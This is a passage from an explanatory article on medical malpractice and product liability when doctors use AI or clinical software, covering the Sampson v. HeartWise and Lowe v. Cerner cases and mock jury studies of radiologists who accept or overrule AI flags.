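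Claims against developers face more obstacles. Courts have hesitated to treat software as a product, and federal clearance of a medical device can block some state-law claims. Most states also require a plaintiff suing a manufacturer to show that a reasonable, safer design existed. Plaintiffs often lost because they could show that the software had made an error but not how or why. In one non-medical case, the court dismissed the design claims, reasoning that algorithms are not products and that liability might raise free-speech problems.

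This seems to conflict with *Skounakis*, where the plaintiff did not have to explain the program, but the two plaintiffs criticised different things. Someone who claims that software has a defective design has to identify the defect, whereas Decter argued only that the treatment the program recommended was medically wrong. His approach would not help a patient who could not point to anything wrong with the output before the injury. It also assumes that a program can fall below a standard of care, which Weiss considers an open question because practising doctors may not know how accurate such a program should be.

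Mello and Guha also found that courts do not appear to distinguish AI from older software, and they worry that a ruling about one will affect the other even where the differences matter. For now, this tendency makes *Skounakis* more useful to lawyers than its age and technology would suggest, although no judge has to follow it.

### The missing medical rulings

As of December 2026, no reported English-language court decision appears to have resolved whether a clinician was negligent for relying on an AI system. An unpublished ruling like *Skounakis* could have gone largely unnoticed, but several surveys support this. The law firm HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* finds little case law on duty, causation or how to divide liability when patients claim that AI tools injured them. When the American Medical Association asked in November 2026 for laws to protect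 doctors from liability for AI errors, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) named only one lawsuit as an example, the Alabama heart-screening case.

Mansi and Riedl (2025) made the most systematic count, in *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools for Healthcare*. They searched three databases and collected 12 entries for US legal cases and 19 reports of harm that had not necessarily reached court. None involved a claim against a physician for a decision made with an AI tool. Eleven of the legal entries concerned clinical decisions, and in all 11 someone other than the patient's doctor had used the software, mostly an insurer refusing to pay for care or a state government cutting benefits.

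Two of the lawsuits appear twice, so the sample is smaller than it looks. The legal entries also omit both *Skounakis* and *Sampson*, perhaps because the databases focus on AI and leave out older software. Mansi and Riedl therefore give good evidence that claims over doctors' use of AI were rare by mid-2025, but not that there were none.

Newer lawsuits have not filled the gap. *Winters v. OpenAI*, filed in 2026, is against an AI developer rather than a healthcare provider. A Florida man alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him and accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* considers what the legal theories in the case might mean for healthcare providers.

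The shortage of rulings doesn't show that doctors are using AI carefully. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains that most malpractice cases settle without a public record, and those that reach court can take years. In *Skounakis*, evidence gathering alone took three years. Mello adds that few negligent injuries of any kind lead to claims.

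British regulators have begun to receive complaints about clinicians' use of AI. The General Medical Council received eight about doctors in 2025 and another six in the first half of 2026, according to the health service magazine HSJ (2026). Six of the eight from 2025 ended at the initial screening. The other two led to investigations, one of which had closed by July 2026. The regulator of nurses and midwives received five referrals over the same 18 months, and one went to a full investigation. The General Medical Council has told doctors that they remain "responsible for the decisions they take" when they use AI, which rules out blaming the software but leaves open how much checking they must do.

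*Augmentation or erosion?* supports a more specific recommendation from Sokol that clinicians should have a reason for accepting or rejecting a system's recommendation beyond the fact that the system produced it, and should record that reason. Sotillo could have done this by recording Skounakis's body mass index and the drug labels' information about the combination. Writing only "reviewed and agreed" would have given her no new information, but recording these details would probably have alerted her to the problem.

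It is less certain whether a missing note would count against a doctor in court. Berz compares two English cases. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, an employer had not taken required noise measurements, and the court treated its evidence with scepticism. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, the court refused to draw the claimant's inference from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. Doctors have a general duty to keep records, but no court appears to have decided whether it covers their reasons for accepting an AI recommendation. If it does not, a doctor who clicks "approve" and writes nothing may be no worse off than one who records a careful review.

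## The heart report that said normal: Sampson v. HeartWise

The expert in *Skounakis* could see that the program had recommended a dangerous pair of drugs, but a reassuring result gives a doctor less to question. In 2015 a heart-screening program in Alabama classified a young man's ultrasound as normal, and he died within weeks. His widow's lawsuit reached the Alabama Supreme Court, and Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* reproduces the decision of 26 May 2023.

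### A clean bill of health

Lowell Sampson died in December 2014, aged 56, of right ventricular dysplasia, a congenital defect in one of the heart's two lower chambers. His family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. His daughter, a nurse, recommended the Isaac Health clinic in Albertville, owned by two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor. The clinic offered a program of up to 31 tests under licence from HeartWise, a company based in Austin, Texas.

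Lowell's son Joshua, who was 29, took the tests on 21 August 2015. The clinic's sonographer used ultrasound to measure his left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. HeartWise staff routinely typed patients' measurements into the company's software, which labelled each result "normal" or "abnormal". Saylor reviewed the resulting report. On 18 September a nurse practitioner went through it with Joshua and advised him to lose weight, exercise and give up tobacco. According to his mother, he asked whether he was healthy and could go on with his life, and the nurse practitioner said yes.

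Joshua collapsed at home 17 days later and died the same day. An autopsy found that hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle, had fatally disturbed his heart's rhythm. The cardiomyopathy was a different congenital disease from his father's.

Saylor testified that "no one interpreted" the ultrasound images before Joshua died. He did not believe that HeartWise had received them, and the company's representative said that no independent doctor reviewed the data before the report went back to the clinic. The only assessment of the ultrasound was therefore the software's classification of the sonographer's measurements. Saylor could not have known from the word "normal" whether that classification was right, but his own clinic had made the images, and he could have asked someone to read them.

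Saylor did interpret the electrocardiogram (EKG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and called it normal. One of the widow's two experts, the family doctor Jared Ellis, accepted that the EKG could be read as normal. The other, the cardiologist Joseph Salloum, thought its quality was so poor that he would have repeated it.

### Four claims

Alicia Sampson, Joshua's widow, sued HeartWise, the clinic and the two doctors for wrongful death. A trial judge ruled for all of them in September 2022, four days before the trial was due to start. The Alabama Supreme Court upheld that ruling on two of her claims and reversed it on the other two.

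| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by HeartWise | Rejected | The medical judgements she criticised were the doctors' responsibility, and she had no evidence that HeartWise did its own work badly |
| Fraud by HeartWise | Sent back | A jury could find that the company's website helped persuade Joshua to go |
| Fraud by the clinic | Rejected | Joshua was already at the clinic when he saw the advertising there |
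| Negligence by the doctors and the clinic | Sent back | They had never asked the trial judge to dismiss this claim |

The last ruling was purely procedural. The doctors and the clinic had asked for judgment only on fraud, and had stated in writing that their motion did not address negligence. So Alicia had no reason to defend the negligence claim before the judge threw it out. Two justices dissented because they thought she should have asked him to correct the mistake before appealing.

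The court said that interpreting scans and deciding whether to refer Joshua to a specialist "clearly belonged" to the doctors, but none of the justices decided whether Nixon or Saylor had been careless. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published account of a verdict, settlement or later ruling in the case.

### What the licence left to the clinic

HeartWise argued that it had no duty to diagnose or treat Joshua. Under its licence, the clinic kept "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", and HeartWise processed the reports to help the doctors. The company compared its program to an X-ray, which a doctor orders and then interprets. But HeartWise's software gave Saylor a classification of an image that nobody had interpreted, rather than an image to interpret.

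HLC cites the case as an example of how a contract can protect a developer from a negligence claim. The licence certainly helped HeartWise, but according to Justia's summary, the court rejected the claim for "multiple reasons". The court used the licence to work out which tasks HeartWise had taken on. It did not treat the licence as a waiver of the rights of Joshua, who was not a party to it.

Alicia relied on an earlier Alabama case in which a hotel vending machine electrocuted a child. The court in that case let a jury consider whether the distributor, which had a contract with the hotel, also owed a duty to people whom a faulty machine might foreseeably injure. In *Sampson*, the court accepted that an error in a HeartWise report could foreseeably hurt a patient. It also accepted that HeartWise would have been responsible for entering data incorrectly or using inaccurate protocols, the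 rules the software used to classify results.

But Alicia had not alleged either error, and had no evidence of one. Neither of her experts testified that the software should have flagged a problem. She suggested on appeal that HeartWise had designed the program badly, but she had not said so in her complaint, and her experts did not support the claim. Her criticisms also concerned medical care, which in Alabama falls under a malpractice statute that she conceded did not cover HeartWise.

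A developer whose software applies the wrong threshold probably could not use such a licence to defeat a claim. By the same reasoning, the maker of the weight-loss program in *Skounakis* probably could not have rebutted the allegation that its recommendation was dangerous merely by telling doctors to read the drug labels.

Terms like these are also a poor guide to what a doctor can do in practice. A doctor may have "final decision-making authority" but lack the information or time for a meaningful review. Saylor could have used his authority to get the images read, but a doctor given only a risk score might not know when a closer review is needed.

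### What the advertising promised

In court, HeartWise said its screening program left diagnosis to doctors, but in its brochure it told patients that the assessment would eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis" for conditions including heart disease.

To prove fraud, Alicia had to show that HeartWise made a false statement about an important fact, that Joshua reasonably relied on it, and that harm followed. The court considered only reliance, because HeartWise had not raised the other points before the trial judge. There was little evidence of reliance. Joshua's mother thought the family had probably looked at the website together, but she did not know what he had read. He had written on the clinic's form that he heard about the clinic from his sister, and his mother agreed that he would have gone on his sister's advice.

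The majority held that a jury could still find that the website had helped persuade Joshua. Justice Cook dissented because nobody had identified a false statement that Joshua had read and relied on. That objection may be hard to answer at trial, but the ruling shows that a developer can defeat a negligence claim by calling its product a screening tool and still face a fraud claim for advertising it to patients as something more.

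The brochure did disclose an important limit by describing the ultrasound as a check of the left ventricle. It added that an abnormal result might call for a complete echocardiogram, a full ultrasound examination of the heart. Ellis doubted that patients would understand how much of the heart the limited scan left out, but their doctors should have known.

### The wrong program for a man of 29

Salloum criticised the clinic for using the program on Joshua at all. He testified that HeartWise had built it for people "in their 50's". It checked for problems such as diseased neck arteries and a bulging abdominal aorta, which are almost unknown at Joshua's age, 29. He saw no sense in giving Joshua and his mother the same screening.

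The program was also poorly suited to the reason Joshua came. His father had died of a disease of the right ventricle, but the program's ultrasound measured the left, so even a correct "normal" result would not have shown whether Joshua had the same disease.

A normal result is less reassuring when the patient's risk was already high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quick scan catches 30% of people with an inherited heart disease and gives no false positives. Among 10,000 young adults with no family history, 20 have the disease. The scan catches 6 of them and misses 14, so someone with a normal result has about a 1 in 700 chance of having it. Among 1,000 close relatives of people with the disease, 100 have it. The scan catches 30 and misses 70, so a relative with a normal result still has about a 1 in 14 chance.

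A doctor can work this out without knowing how the software reaches its results, as long as she knows why the patient came and roughly how often the scan misses the disease. Salloum's criticism fits a prediction by David Simon, a law professor at Northeastern University, who told Medical Economics (2025) that the cases involving doctors will be those where a device works properly but the doctor's use of it departs from the standard of care.

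A patient's lawyer can prove this kind of breach relatively easily. The patient's age and family history are in the file, and the maker's literature should describe what the program tests. Another doctor can compare the two. The defendant gains little by arguing that the software was a black box, because the mistake came before there was any output to assess.

This argument is weaker when nobody knows which patients a tool suits. Salloum could use HeartWise's list of tests to explain the mismatch, but a machine-learning model may not come with a comparable list, and a hospital may have chosen it without consulting the doctor who uses it.

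Alicia would also have to prove causation. She alleged that a thorough examination would have revealed Joshua's condition and led to him receiving a defibrillator, a device that corrects dangerous heart rhythms. If the clinic had ordered a complete echocardiogram because of his father's disease, it might well have found Joshua's condition, even though the two were different. No court appears to have ruled on that question.

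Salloum's evidence helped Alicia against the clinic but hurt her against HeartWise. An expert who says that a doctor chose the wrong tool usually implies that the tool would have been fine for somebody else. Salloum said more than once that he was "not criticizing HeartWise", and the court quoted him in rejecting the negligence claim against the company.

### The order that started at 10 a.m.

Six months before *Sampson*, the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let a claim under Virginia law proceed against the maker of a hospital record system, even though a doctor had approved the order that went wrong (*Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation*, 2022). In April 2016, the surgeon Alexandria Booth removed the gall bladder of Michael Taylor, who was 25 and had sleep apnea. She wanted the hospital to monitor his blood oxygen continuously, with an alarm if the level fell.

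Booth entered the order at 4:34 p.m. and chose "daily" and "once" from the menus. Choosing "once" set the start time to a default of 10 a.m. the next day, which the hospital had chosen to suit its pharmacy. The entry screen still showed 4:34 p.m. The actual start time appeared on the next screen, in the last of 30 orders, and she would have had to scroll to see it. The software let her approve all 30 at once without viewing the details of each, and she did. Taylor went without continuous monitoring overnight. The next morning he stopped breathing and suffered brain damage.

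His grandmother, Ruby Lowe, settled with the hospital and Booth's employer, then sought $50 million from Cerner. The trial judge ruled for the company. Yeary (2020), writing on a drug and device law blog, stressed that the hospital had configured the system itself and used it for six years before the injury.

The Fourth Circuit reversed that decision by two votes to one. It held that a jury could find design defects in two features Cerner had built into the software: the misleading time on the entry screen and the option to approve orders without viewing them. Lowe's experts had compared these features with published usability standards for health records. One standard called for "forgiveness", meaning software should help users avoid mistakes and recover from them easily.

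The judges also allowed a claim that Cerner had failed to warn users about the default time. In 2009 a doctor at another hospital complained that the software had delayed a patient's medication until the next day. Cerner responded by making the start time brighter on that hospital's screens.

Boranian (2022), on the same blog as Yeary, points out that the system had displayed the correct time when it asked Booth to confirm her orders. Judge Wilkinson made the same point in his dissent and added that hospital staff had overlooked the anaesthesiologist's separate order for monitoring and missed a check of Taylor's vital signs. The majority replied that an injury can have several causes under Virginia law, so Lowe did not have to rule out the others. Cerner could avoid liability on this ground only by proving that someone else's negligence had entirely displaced its own.

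*Lowe* and *Sampson* conflict less than their results suggest. Lowe's experts explained what was wrong with particular features of the software, whereas Alicia's experts did not fault HeartWise's design. A doctor's approval did not automatically protect the maker in either case. The Fourth Circuit's opinion in *Lowe* is unpublished and not binding, and there appears to be no public report of how the case against Cerner ended.

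Booth signed 30 orders, including one whose start time she had not seen, so her signature alone does not show that she reviewed each one. The Fourth Circuit thought a jury could blame Cerner for making it so easy to sign without looking. The ruling gives software makers a reason to make errors visible before a doctor signs. It does not excuse Booth, who could have found the mistake by scrolling, but because of the settlement, no court had to decide whether she was negligent.

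### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

Manufacturers of drugs and medical devices have a defence that resembles HeartWise's argument. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, they must warn doctors about a product's risks but do not have to warn patients directly. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) explains the reasoning: doctors have the expertise to weigh the risks and benefits, know their patients, and are best placed to advise them.

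The doctrine limits claims about warnings, so it would not by itself have defeated the design claim in *Lowe* or the fraud claim in *Sampson*. The Alabama court did not apply it. Its protection is also narrower in some states than it first appears. In 2024, California's Supreme Court considered whether patients who say their doctor was inadequately warned must show that a stronger warning would have changed what the doctor prescribed. According to Winston & Strawn's *Product Liability & Mass Torts Digest*, the court recognised a new way for these patients to prove that the inadequate warning caused their injury.

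Whether the doctrine suits opaque software depends largely on what the maker can tell the doctor. A maker might disclose that it tested a program only on people over 50, that the scan covers one chamber of the heart, or that it misses 30% of cases. A doctor can apply those facts to her patient, much as she would the facts on a drug label. She can do almost nothing with a general warning that "results may be inaccurate."

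Duffourc and Gerke (2024), in *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare’s Black-Box AI Era*, argue that users who cannot see how an AI system reached a result may find it difficult or impossible to recognise its errors. They cite a system that rated pneumonia patients as low risk if they also had asthma. Such patients had done well in the training data because hospitals gave them more intensive care. A doctor who knows about this flaw can disregard a low score for a patient with asthma. Until someone discovers the flaw, the maker cannot warn her, and she has to rely on her own knowledge that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. With a less familiar risk factor, she might have no reason to doubt the score.

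In that situation the doctrine could leave the patient without compensation, because the maker has warned the doctor of everything it knew and the doctor has acted reasonably on what she was told. Duffourc and Gerke expect such gaps when a system has worked as designed and its maker has followed the safety rules. Proposals to make developers liable are partly a response to that problem.

The doctrine fits even less well if no doctor examines the evidence. Crowell & Moring's *Shifting Liability* warns that makers could lose the defence when AI takes over some of a doctor's decisions, for example by picking out normal images that no doctor then needs to review. HeartWise did not sell its program for that purpose, but Joshua's ultrasound went through much the same process. Saylor was formally the intermediary between the company and the patient, but he could have exercised independent judgement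 about the ultrasound only if he, or someone he asked, had looked at the images.

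## The missed brain bleed: mock juries when doctor and AI disagree

The doctors in *Skounakis* and *Sampson* went along with the software. A doctor may also overrule a program that turns out to be right, and the patient's lawyer then has a record of the warning the doctor dismissed. There are no verdicts showing how juries would treat such a case, so researchers have run mock jury studies, in which members of the public judge an invented lawsuit whose facts the researchers vary. Two of the main studies concern radiologists, partly because, as Penn State explains, AI is further along in radiology than elsewhere in medicine, which makes the scenario plausible.

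### Five versions of one mistake

Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues published the first of these studies in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 1,334 adults in the United States whose primary language was English (Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). Of these, 652 read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and 682 read about one who missed lung cancer in a patient who later died. Everyone answered the same question, which in legal terms concerned breach: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" The researchers counted a "no" as siding with the plaintiff.

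Each participant read one of five versions, chosen at random. The radiologist's mistake and the patient's injury were the same in all five, and only the information about AI differed. Two versions included an error rate for the tool. One gave a false omission rate (the share of all-clear results that are wrong) of 1%, and the other gave a false discovery rate (the share of flags that are wrong) of 50%. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* lists the share of participants who sided with the plaintiff in each version.

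| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, but 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI correctly flagged what the radiologist had missed, the share of mock jurors who sided against her rose by about 17 percentage points in the first case and 13 in the second. An AI that made the same mistake she did gave her no measurable protection. The share was 56.3% without AI and 50.0% with it, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

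More than half the participants blamed the radiologist even when she had no AI. Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, thought this was a general problem in such lawsuits. Once someone has pointed out an abnormality and jurors can see it, they find it hard to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. Normally this happens in court, years later, but when an AI flags the abnormality before the radiologist signs her report, the plaintiff no longer depends on hindsight alone.

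That makes the extra blame partly defensible. A doctor who has received a warning has more reason to look again, and a juror can think so without overestimating AI. Bernstein suspects that overestimating AI also plays a part. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), he says people often fall into thinking "AI is magic and gets everything perfect". The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the warning never came from a human colleague. If participants had blamed the radiologist just as much for dismissing a colleague's warning, the extra blame would have little to do with AI.

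Disclosing the error rate removed the penalty in the brain-bleed case. Blame fell from 72.9% to 48.8%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result without AI. The evidence from the cancer case is much weaker. When participants learned that half the flags were wrong, blame fell by only 5.6 points, and with about 136 people in each group, a drop that small could easily be chance. Bernstein's team suggested that participants may have seen the two diseases and their outcomes differently.

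The 34.0% figure seems odd because those participants blamed the radiologist less, even though they had learned that the tool's all-clears were almost always right. The researchers think that any mention of the tool's imperfection may remind people that perception is fallible. Alternatively, participants may have reasonably inferred that if a tool this good missed the bleed, the bleed was probably hard to see. In a real trial, the patient's lawyer could counter this inference by showing the jury the scan.

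### Why most flags can be false

An invented example shows why the error rate matters so much. A hospital runs 1,000 brain scans through an AI tool, and 20 of them show a bleed. The tool has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the bleeds, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it clears 90% of the healthy scans. It therefore flags 18 of the 20 bleeds and 98 of the 980 healthy scans. The share of its flags that are false is

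98 ÷ (18 + 98) = 84%.

Fewer than one in six of the tool's flags in this hospital are right, but a juror who hears that the tool is "90% accurate" would probably assume that nine in ten are.

Suppose the radiologist reviews all 116 flagged scans, correctly dismisses the 98 false flags, confirms 17 of the bleeds and wrongly dismisses one. She has made the right call on 115 of 116 scans, but the 98 healthy patients have no reason to sue her. Only the wrongly dismissed flag reaches court, where jurors see that the tool was right and the doctor was wrong. Unless someone tells them the false discovery rate, they can't know about the other scans.

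That rate depends on how common bleeds are among the patients, as well as on the tool. If the same tool runs in an emergency department where 100 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, it flags 90 bleeds and 90 healthy scans, so half its flags are false. Of the 820 scans it clears, 10 show bleeds, which is a false omission rate of 1.2%. Those figures almost match the ones in Bernstein's experiment. A lawyer who uses an error rate from a different kind of hospital could mislead the jury badly, and a hospital that has never counted its own false flags has no reliable rate to give them.

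The choice of statistic matters too. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on both of Bernstein's studies, said in AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) that "simple things like false positive rates" can have a big influence on juries. Strictly, a false positive rate is the share of healthy scans that the tool flags. A juror might well take the 10% rate in both of these hospitals as proof that the tool is reliable, so the radiologist's lawyer would do better to cite the 84%.

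A high false discovery rate doesn't entitle a radiologist to ignore flags, though. In the first hospital, a flag raises the chance of a bleed from 2% to nearly 16%. Suppose ignoring a real bleed costs $1 million, and a careful look at a flagged scan takes $30 of the radiologist's time and catches nine bleeds in ten. By the fuller version of Hand's formula, each look saves an average of 0.9 × 0.155 × $1,000,000, or about $140,000, so she plainly owes every flagged patient that look. The error rate can excuse her only for disagreeing with the flag afterwards.

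AI tools do flag some bleeds that radiologists miss. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 emergency scans, 176 of which showed bleeding. The tools flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed, and many of their false flags were easy for a human reader to dismiss. A second radiologist found 16 of the 24 but missed the other eight. If one of those eight patients sued, the radiologist could fairly say that a colleague had missed the same bleed. That would count under a standard based on what competent radiologists do, but the mock jurors heard no evidence like this.

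### Reading the scan twice

The first experiment also did not tell participants how carefully the radiologist had considered the AI's flag. In March 2026, Bernstein's team published a second experiment in *Nature Health*, this time varying the radiologist's procedure.

The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor wanted to give t-PA, a stroke drug that can worsen bleeding in the brain, so the patient first had a CT scan to rule out a bleed. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

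In one version, the radiologist interpreted the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she interpreted it without the AI, then again after seeing the flag, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a preprint of the study, reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when she read it twice. A gap that large would very rarely occur by chance (p = 0.0002). Penn State says participants were "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading, but the relative increase is 41%.

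The second reading reduced blame only to roughly the level in the earlier experiment when the radiologist used no AI, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). More than half the participants still found against her.

Before they read the case, participants learned that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge "ordinarily used by radiologists". This standard is close to one based on custom, but participants apparently had no evidence of what radiologists ordinarily do with an AI flag, so they had to guess. Many seem to have assumed that a careful radiologist reads the scan herself first.

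The experiment changed two things at once: the number of readings, and whether the radiologist formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. The researchers acknowledge this, concluding that the penalty shrinks when she reads twice "or at least" gives an interpretation before using the AI. The difference matters to a busy practice because, if forming an opinion first is what reduces the penalty, a radiologist could record hers, open the AI's result and reread only the scans where the two differ. In the first invented hospital, she would reread about 100 of every 1,000 scans.

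Radiologists also have a medical reason to read a scan before seeing the AI's answer. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein said his team's other work had found that wrong AI answers caused radiologists to make errors on cases they had got right without it. A radiologist who has already written down her own reading can compare it with the AI's answer, which makes her review more likely to be meaningful.

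But in the experiment, the patient suffered the same injury despite the second reading. Participants blamed the radiologist less because the story mentioned an extra step, and they weren't told how long it took or what she looked at. The result therefore can't show whether a jury would distinguish a careful second reading from a sign-off done as a formality that produced the same entry in the records. A patient's lawyer would certainly try to show jurors the difference. It is also unknown whether reading the scan twice would help a radiologist when the AI missed the bleed too.

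### Standard care and unusual advice

AI tools also recommend treatments, and in those cases the doctor has no image to re-read. In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen considered eight scenarios. In each, an AI system recommended either standard or nonstandard care, its advice was either right or wrong, and the doctor either followed or rejected it. They concluded that the doctor would face liability only if she departed from standard care and injured the patient, whatever the AI had recommended. Ridley writes in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* that the "safest" use of medical AI is therefore as a confirmatory tool. A doctor would accept its advice when it matched what she would have done anyway and reject it otherwise. The three scholars considered this a flaw in the law, since an AI that performs better than doctors must sometimes disagree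 with them, and patients would lose the benefit if doctors rejected its advice whenever it did.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested whether potential jurors think this way. In March 2020 they gave a sample of US adults a story adapted from the 2019 article. The hospital's AI system advises a doctor treating ovarian cancer to give either the standard 900 mg of a chemotherapy drug every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, on a scale from 1 to 7 where higher meant more reasonable.

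*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. It included physicians because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide whether a doctor was careless. The table gives the average ratings.

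| Participants | Accepted standard advice | Rejected standard advice | Accepted nonstandard advice | Rejected nonstandard advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 (Tobia and colleagues) | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults, 2023 (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

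The paper prints the physicians' rating for accepting nonstandard advice as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale. Its other statistics fit 6.07.

The last two columns provide the most direct test of the 2019 prediction. A doctor who rejects nonstandard advice gives standard care, so she should be safer from liability than one who accepts it. None of the four groups rated her clearly more reasonable, and the 2020 US participants rated her less reasonable. Every group rated the doctor who rejected standard advice least reasonable; she had departed from both normal practice and the AI. Tobia and colleagues call this pattern "follow both", because people seem to give a doctor credit for standard care and separate credit for taking the AI's advice.

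Tacconelli and colleagues call the ratings for accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice "equivalent" because the gap is smaller than half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points among the US adults. That definition is generous enough to include the 2020 gap of 0.54 points, which was statistically significant. The physicians' results also fit the label "follow both" less well. They rated accepting nonstandard advice as highly as accepting standard advice, and the statistical interaction that supports "follow both" in the other groups did not appear in theirs. With only about 60 physicians per version, the data can't rule out that they simply favoured whoever followed the AI.

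Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would strengthen as AI became more common. But in the US studies, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different recruitment companies and slightly different wording. Still, relying on the 2020 figures alone would overstate how much jurors resent a doctor who overrules AI.

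Neither dosage study included a doctor without AI, so neither can show whether accepting advice protects a doctor or rejecting it harms her. Bernstein's first experiment did include one, and found that disagreeing with the AI harmed the doctor while agreeing made no measurable difference. That result may not carry over from missed diagnoses to dosages. In the dosage stories, the doctor who accepted the advice followed a recommendation that turned out badly, and the doctor who rejected it had apparently turned down the better treatment. Participants were therefore more forgiving of a mistake the doctor shared with the AI than of one she made alone.

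The 2019 prediction could still be right about the law. A judge can end a malpractice case before trial if no reasonable jury could find for the patient. If nobody disputes that the doctor gave standard care, a judge may well do so, and jurors' opinions of AI would never matter. This protection is probably weaker in states that have moved from a standard of custom towards one of reasonable care. Tobia and colleagues also asked whether most physicians would have made the same decision, which is closer to a question about custom, and found the same effects. Laypeople without expert guidance seem to treat the AI's advice as a clue to what doctors normally do.

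### What an online jury leaves out

The participants in these studies read a short scenario and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses from each side, follow a judge's instructions and argue with each other before they vote. Tobia and colleagues point out that experts might shift the results if, for example, laypeople tend to believe whichever expert favours AI. An expert for the radiologist could also explain false flags far more fully than is possible with a single percentage.

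Deliberation could make the AI penalty larger. Suppose 12 people vote before discussing the brain-bleed case, and each has the same chance of siding with the patient as the participants in Bernstein's first experiment. At least seven would side with the patient in about 56% of juries without AI, and in about 92% where the AI had flagged the bleed. If the first majority usually prevails, a 17-point gap in individual votes becomes a gap of about 36 points in jury verdicts. Experts or judicial instructions could just as well make the penalty smaller.

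The studies also do not test much of what a patient has to prove. Bernstein's participants answered only the question about breach, and Tacconelli's participants read that the treatment had undoubtedly caused the harm. In a real case about t-PA, the radiologist's lawyer might argue that the stroke would have caused much of the damage anyway, and a jury that thought she was careless might still award little or nothing.

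Another concern is that both studies excluded many participants, whereas a court can't drop jurors for misunderstanding the evidence. Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 of 2,060 people for failing comprehension checks, although including them did not change the findings. The later study kept only 1,202 of its 2,291 US adults.

The experiments still matter because their findings could affect settlements before any court has tested them. Lawyers settling a malpractice case consider what a jury would probably do, and an insurer with no verdicts to consult may treat a 73% figure from an online survey as the best estimate available.

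### Defer, test again or write it down

None of these experiments observed how doctors respond to the risk of a lawsuit, but radiologists have a fairly clear incentive not to disagree with AI. Grayson Baird, who worked on both of Bernstein's studies, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

Always deferring to the AI would be a poor response. In the first invented hospital, a radiologist who endorsed every flag would report 98 bleeds that did not exist. Some of those patients would be having strokes caused by clots, and they too could sue if her report kept them from getting t-PA. Bernstein's experiments never included a doctor who followed a false flag, so they don't show whether jurors would forgive her for trusting the AI. The dosage studies suggest that jurors might, since participants were fairly lenient towards doctors who accepted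 bad advice.

Ordering another test is more tempting because it lets a radiologist avoid both contradicting the AI and endorsing it. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), Bernstein says he worries about defensive medicine, the tests and treatments that doctors order mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Some British family doctors expect chatbots to have the same effect. In *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, a survey of general practitioners, one feared that "a patient will sue me for not doing a million tests" that ChatGPT had suggested. Comments like these don't show how many doctors have changed what they do.

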